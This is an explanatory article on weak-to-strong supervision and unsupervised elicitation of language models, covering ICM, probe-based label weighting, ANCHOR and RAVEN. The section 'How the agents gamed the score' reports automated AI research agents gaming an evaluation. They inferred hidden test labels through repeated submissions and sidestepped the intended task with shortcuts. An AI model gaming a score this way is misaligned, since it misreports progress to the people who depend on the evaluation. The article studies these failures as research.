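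In critic training, the student writes critiques of the answers, and reinforcement learning trains it to write ones that help the teacher judge. The post doesn't explain how the researchers scored a critique. A developer could use the teacher's training pairs, where the correct label is known, and reward a critique if the teacher picks the right answer after reading it. Rewarding critiques for making the teacher more confident would be riskier, since a persuasive false critique would also earn the reward.

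The fourth method, unsupervised elicitation, does not use the teacher's labels. The researchers used a version based on the student's zero-shot predictions, the answers it gives without seeing any examples.

### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced the fullest form of this method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM has a pretrained model label a set of examples and searches for the labels that fit together best. For preferences, each example is a claim that one response is more helpful and harmless than another, and the label is "true" or "false".

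The score of a labelled set D has two parts:

U(D) = α · [sum over i of log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples)] − conflicts

- The first part is mutual predictability. It measures how well the model predicts the label yᵢ of example xᵢ when its prompt contains the other examples and their labels.
- The second part is logical consistency. It counts pairs of labels that can't both be right, such as "true" for both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A".
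- α sets the weight of predictability against consistency. The researchers used values from 20 to 50.

The paper illustrates the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, that cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Labeling them false, true, false, true, in that order, is consistent, and all four labels follow one idea of harmlessness, so each helps to predict the rest. The opposite labels are equally consistent, but the pretrained model assigns them a lower probability, so what it learned about the word "harmless" in pretraining replaces the supervisor's labels.

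Testing every possible set of labels would take too long, so the search builds one up:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
3. If this creates a conflict, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the new set if its score is higher. If the score has fallen by d, keep it anyway with probability exp(−d / T).

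The temperature T starts at 10 and falls during the search. A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being kept at the start and about a 21% chance by the thousandth step. Keeping some of these changes lets the search recover from bad early labels. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

The consistency check matters most for preferences. Without it, the search on Alpaca, a set of paired assistant responses, nearly always ended with every claim labelled "true", since that makes each label easy to predict.

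Finetuning on the model's own labels gave these accuracies, in per cent:

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to GSM8K problems | 78.1 (correct) | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Spotting false answers in TruthfulQA | 92.0 (correct) | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Choosing the better Alpaca response | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5 (correct) | 77.0 | 79.7 |

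The blog task comes closest to supervising a superhuman model, because people were right only 60% of the time. On Alpaca, one person labelled each training pair, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four people, so noise in individual judgements may explain part of the 2.5-point advantage over human labels.

The researchers also took correct labels and flipped some at random to match the accuracy of the model's own labels. These worked substantially worse than the model's own as examples in a prompt. Tao and Li had likewise found that a small model's errors did less harm than the same number of random errors. Wen, Ankner and colleagues suspect that the model's own labels fit its understanding of the task better. If so, those labels can bring out that understanding but can't correct it.

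### A reward model without human labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues then used the method to train a chat assistant. The pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, labelled which output in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. These examples were too long to fit in one prompt, so the researchers split the data into parts, finetuned a model on all but one part, and had it relabel that part. When labels conflicted, they kept the most confident one.

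An assistant was trained for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on these labels. A second assistant was trained using a reward model based on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. The production reward model of Claude Opus 4, a larger model, scored the two assistants about equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding.

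On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the Sonnet 4 reward model trained on 5,000 human-labelled pairs was more accurate on average than the unsupervised one. On two of the hardest parts it reached 66%, while most of the others scored close to chance. Equal scores from a third reward model therefore don't show that the model's own labels were as good as the human ones.

### When another pattern is more salient than truth

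The method can elicit only concepts that the pretrained model already associates with the question. To demonstrate this, Wen, Ankner and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. The model's labels were no more accurate than random guesses.

A model can also label data by the wrong concept. Mutual predictability favours labels that follow a single concept, but several concepts may divide the same data neatly. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats the pretrained model as a prior, a set of initial beliefs, and proves that self-improvement succeeds when that prior closely approximates the process that generated the data. In the vault example, a model that predicts camera images might represent what the camera shows more prominently than where the diamond is. Labels that describe the image would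 then be consistent and easy to predict from one another, but wrong whenever a theft was well hidden.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Instead of ICM, they used a method that needs less compute, in which the model labels examples repeatedly, with its previous labels as the examples in the prompt. Earlier work had found this method's labels about as accurate as ICM's. They also tested several kinds of probe on the model's activations.

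In one test, the model had to choose the correct solution to a GSM8K problem from two options. When the prompt stated that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one solution lowered accuracy by less than five points for most methods. In another test, the prompt asked whether public statements, including politicians', were factually correct, and nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

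Methods that learn from unlabelled data can also fail when all or nearly all of the examples are of one kind. To test detection of malicious computer commands, the researchers trained on sets in which 99% or all of the commands were safe, as a developer's real data might be. No method that relied on the unlabelled data scored above 0.75, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A probe trained on a separate, easy task with known answers reached 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 on an eight-billion-parameter one. Canavan and colleagues warn that people would not notice such failures, because they would use these methods where they have no labels to check against.

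### Nine agents and a score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the chat-preference task to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked separately but shared findings on a forum and could copy one another's code. Each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. The agents had no access to the correct labels, but they could send predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned a PGR.

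The agents' best PGR was 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The comparison with the human result of 0.23 is uneven, because the two researchers spent their week tuning four published methods, while the agents could invent new ones and run many more experiments. According to Anthropic's companion article, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents that did not each start with a different suggestion soon converged on similar ideas, but still reached almost three times the human PGR.

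The technical post doesn't explain how the 0.97 method works. It gives pseudocode for five others, with PGRs between 0.62 and 0.93. All five use clues from the student, the teacher or both to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust.

### The method that reached 0.93

This method starts with contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way of finding, without labels, a direction in a model's activations that separates true claims from false ones. The student reads each pair of answers in both orders. The method then uses a probe to look for a direction along which the two readings give confident and opposite results, as they should if the direction represents which answer is better.

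The probe doesn't identify which end of the direction means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with the teacher on most pairs. The teacher has to be right only slightly more than half the time for this choice to be correct, provided the direction represents quality and not some other feature.

If the probe and the teacher agree on a pair, the pair's weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, its weight is a small fraction of the lower confidence. The student trains once on a sample drawn according to these weights.

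CCS can be very weak on its own. Wen, Ankner and colleagues measured its accuracy on the Alpaca preferences at 53.0%. In the agents' method, the probe only has to help identify doubtful labels.

The next stage ignores the teacher. The algorithm makes a small random change to the student's trainable weights, tries both the change and its opposite on 200 unlabelled training pairs, and moves the student towards whichever scores better. The score of a pair is

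[1 − |p − (1 − q)|] · |2p − 1|

where p is the student's probability that the first answer is better, and q is the same probability after the answers swap places. Suppose the student gives answer A a 90% chance in first place. If it then gives B a 10% chance when B comes first, the score is 0.8. If it gives B 90% as well, it is merely favouring the first position, and the score is 0.16.

Finally, the method repeats everything with 16 random seeds and averages the predictions after dropping the most extreme ones. Much of this procedure reduces random error and position bias. But the score measures only confidence and symmetry, so a student that always prefers the longer answer, with full confidence and in either order, gets a perfect score of 1.

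### Estimating when the teacher is wrong

A second method, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the correct label for each pair as unknown and estimates its probability. Before any training, the student judges every pair in both orders using several prompt wordings, which gives a prior probability for each answer. The method also fits a model that predicts how often the teacher errs from features such as the teacher's confidence and how stable the student's judgement is. It then combines the prior with this error model using Bayes' rule.

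Suppose the student gives A an 80% chance of being better, and the teacher prefers B. If the teacher is right on 60% of similar pairs, the probability that A is better is

0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

If the teacher is right on 90% of similar pairs, the result is 0.31. The student trains on these probabilities, and the method then uses the student's improved predictions to estimate the teacher's errors again, twice in all.

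Robust DPO must be given the rate at which preference labels are flipped, because that rate can't be determined from comparisons alone. Here the student's prior provides the missing information. But if the student and teacher are both biased toward a confident tone, their agreement will make the teacher look reliable on exactly the pairs where both are wrong.

### Simpler ways to select labels

One of the remaining three methods, with a PGR of 0.75, trains on the half of the pairs whose weak labels best fit the student's internal representations. A label scores well if a classifier can predict it from those representations and if similar pairs have the same label. This filters out labels that look arbitrary given those representations, but systematic errors are also predictable, so they could easily pass the filter.

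Another method, at 0.62, trains copies of the student on separate halves of the data and has each relabel the half it wasn't trained on, much as label refinement does. It then moves the new labels towards 50% for pairs where the student's loss hardly fell during training.

The method that scored 0.68 trains for two passes on the half of the labels the teacher is most confident in, then for three passes on all the labels at half the learning rate. It resembles two methods the researchers had tuned, but its PGR is about three times their best. The order of training may matter that much, but the agents were also free to adjust their methods against the test score, which may account for part of the difference.

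### How the agents gamed the score

Unlimited submissions let the agents learn from the test. Suppose the test has 1,000 pairs and the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is ten percentage points. One more correct prediction then raises accuracy by 0.1 points and PGR by 0.01. An agent can submit its predictions, change one, resubmit, and infer the correct label from whether the score rises or falls. Agents did this for the five test examples they were least certain about.

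In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. On the maths task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or identified which language model had written each program and how often that model was correct. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours.

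Even without cheating, 0.97 is the highest of many scores on data that guided the agents' choices, so it probably overstates how well the method would do on a fresh test. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, which developers use for tuning.

### Other tasks and a production model

The researchers therefore tested two of the agents' best methods on tasks the agents hadn't used to develop them. The researchers could adjust settings but not change the methods. The student had to judge whether solutions to maths and coding problems were correct.

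| Method | Chat preferences | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | – | 0.75 | Harmful |

The coding result of 0.47 is still about double that of the best human-tuned method. The second method relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much worse for code than for maths. These figures are better evidence of a general improvement than the original 0.97, though they come from the same pair of models.

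The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, within the noise. When the pretrained model had to choose between two answers with a single token, its preferences were too weak to correct the labels in the human-facing data. The researchers suspect that letting it reason first might have helped. Anthropic calls the tested method the agents' most effective, but the technical post identifies it as the Bayesian method, which had a PGR of 0.78. Neither account reports a production test of the method that reached 0.97.

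In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave automated researchers the different task of reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure. They didn't repeat the weak-to-strong experiment.

### Reward models tested on other people's preferences

A single PGR for familiar and unfamiliar data can hide a large difference between the two. In a May 2026 study, Le and colleagues trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others meant to measure the same quality. The helpfulness datasets were HelpSteer3, Anthropic's helpfulness data and UltraFeedback, and the harmlessness datasets were Anthropic's harmlessness data, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL.

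The researchers divided each dataset between teacher and student as Burns and colleagues had. The teachers were a Llama model with one billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion, and each supervised an eight-billion-parameter model from its own family. These are the accuracies of the Llama models after training on HelpSteer3, in per cent:

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic helpfulness | UltraFeedback |
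|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Student with weak labels | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Student with original HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Student trained on the tested dataset's own labels | 79.3 | 72.6 | 77.3 |

The student trained on weak labels was barely better than chance on Anthropic's data. The same model reached only 61.0% when trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels, compared with 72.6% when trained on Anthropic's own labels, so most of the drop came from the change of dataset.

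Across the whole experiment, students trained on weak labels were on average 6.4 points less accurate on unfamiliar datasets than models trained on the tested dataset's labels. About 5.2 points of that gap would have remained if the students had learned from correct labels for the dataset they trained on. The teacher's errors accounted for the other 1.2 points.

Students also kept their advantage over their teachers on unfamiliar data. By the accuracies in the paper, plain training on weak labels beat the teacher in 22 of 24 tests on unfamiliar data, by an average of 2.4 points, and in nine of twelve on familiar data, by an average of 1.2 points. PGR on unfamiliar data could be high even when accuracy is poor, because the ceiling model may transfer badly too.

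The datasets differ in ways that no student could fully reconcile. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 but only 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback, while crowd workers supplied those in Anthropic's data. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of new prompts, new writing styles and different standards. A student that fails on another dataset may have kept all its latent knowledge but learned one group's preferences.

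### Anchoring the student's representations

The researchers' remedy, ANCHOR, keeps the student's internal representations close to those it had before finetuning:

L = L_weak + λ · D

L_weak is the usual loss for matching the teacher's preferences. D is the average squared difference between the student's last-layer activations and those of a frozen copy of the original model, measured over the words of both answers. The setting λ, here 0.0001, controls how strongly D is penalised. This penalty limits changes in the features behind the model's output, unlike the penalty in preference optimisation, which limits changes in the output probabilities.

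ANCHOR raised the Llama student's accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 54.4% to 61.2%, about the level it reached with correct HelpSteer3 labels. The average gain across all the unfamiliar tests was much smaller, at 0.9 points. Stopping training early or making the updates smaller in other ways produced part of the benefit.

In a practical test, the reward models had to pick the best of four answers in UltraFeedback. The Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 picked correctly 48.9% of the time with anchoring and 45.2% without it, compared with 25% for random guessing.

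The method failed when the Qwen student was trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The student scored 56.8%, below the weak teacher's 59.4%. A student trained on correct labels also scored below the teacher, at 58.4%. Anchoring can preserve features the student already has, but the training labels still determine which of those features count as better.

### Teachers who label unfamiliar data

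The weak supervisor can also face unfamiliar data. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained weak models on one kind of data, had them label another kind, and tested the student on the second kind. In an experiment with deliberately corrupted photographs, a student given plain training on the weak labels did worse than its teacher for 11 of 19 types of corruption.

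Unfamiliar data hurt results less in the preference test. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with seven billion, trained with DPO on the teacher's labels. GPT-4o judged the students' answers. The PGR was 22% when the teacher had learned about helpfulness and then labelled harmlessness pairs, and 23% when it had learned about harmlessness itself. But the student in the first case had three times as many training pairs, which may have hidden some of the effect of the teacher's unfamiliarity with harmlessness.

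Jeon and colleagues propose RAVEN, a method that uses several weak teachers and learns how much weight to give each. The student first trains on examples where all the teachers agree. Training then alternates between updating the student and adjusting these weights so that the teachers' combined labels come closer to the student's predictions. With three teachers, RAVEN raised the PGR on harmlessness from 22% to 59%. When teachers trained to judge summaries labelled conversational answers, it rose from 41% to 50%.

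In the image experiments, the most accurate teacher usually ended up with the largest weight, even though the student was never given a correct label. The method works by giving more weight to teachers that agree with the student, so a teacher that makes the same mistakes as the student gains weight too. Reweighting can't remove an error that all the teachers make, and in the preference experiments the three teachers were copies of one model that differed only in their random seeds.
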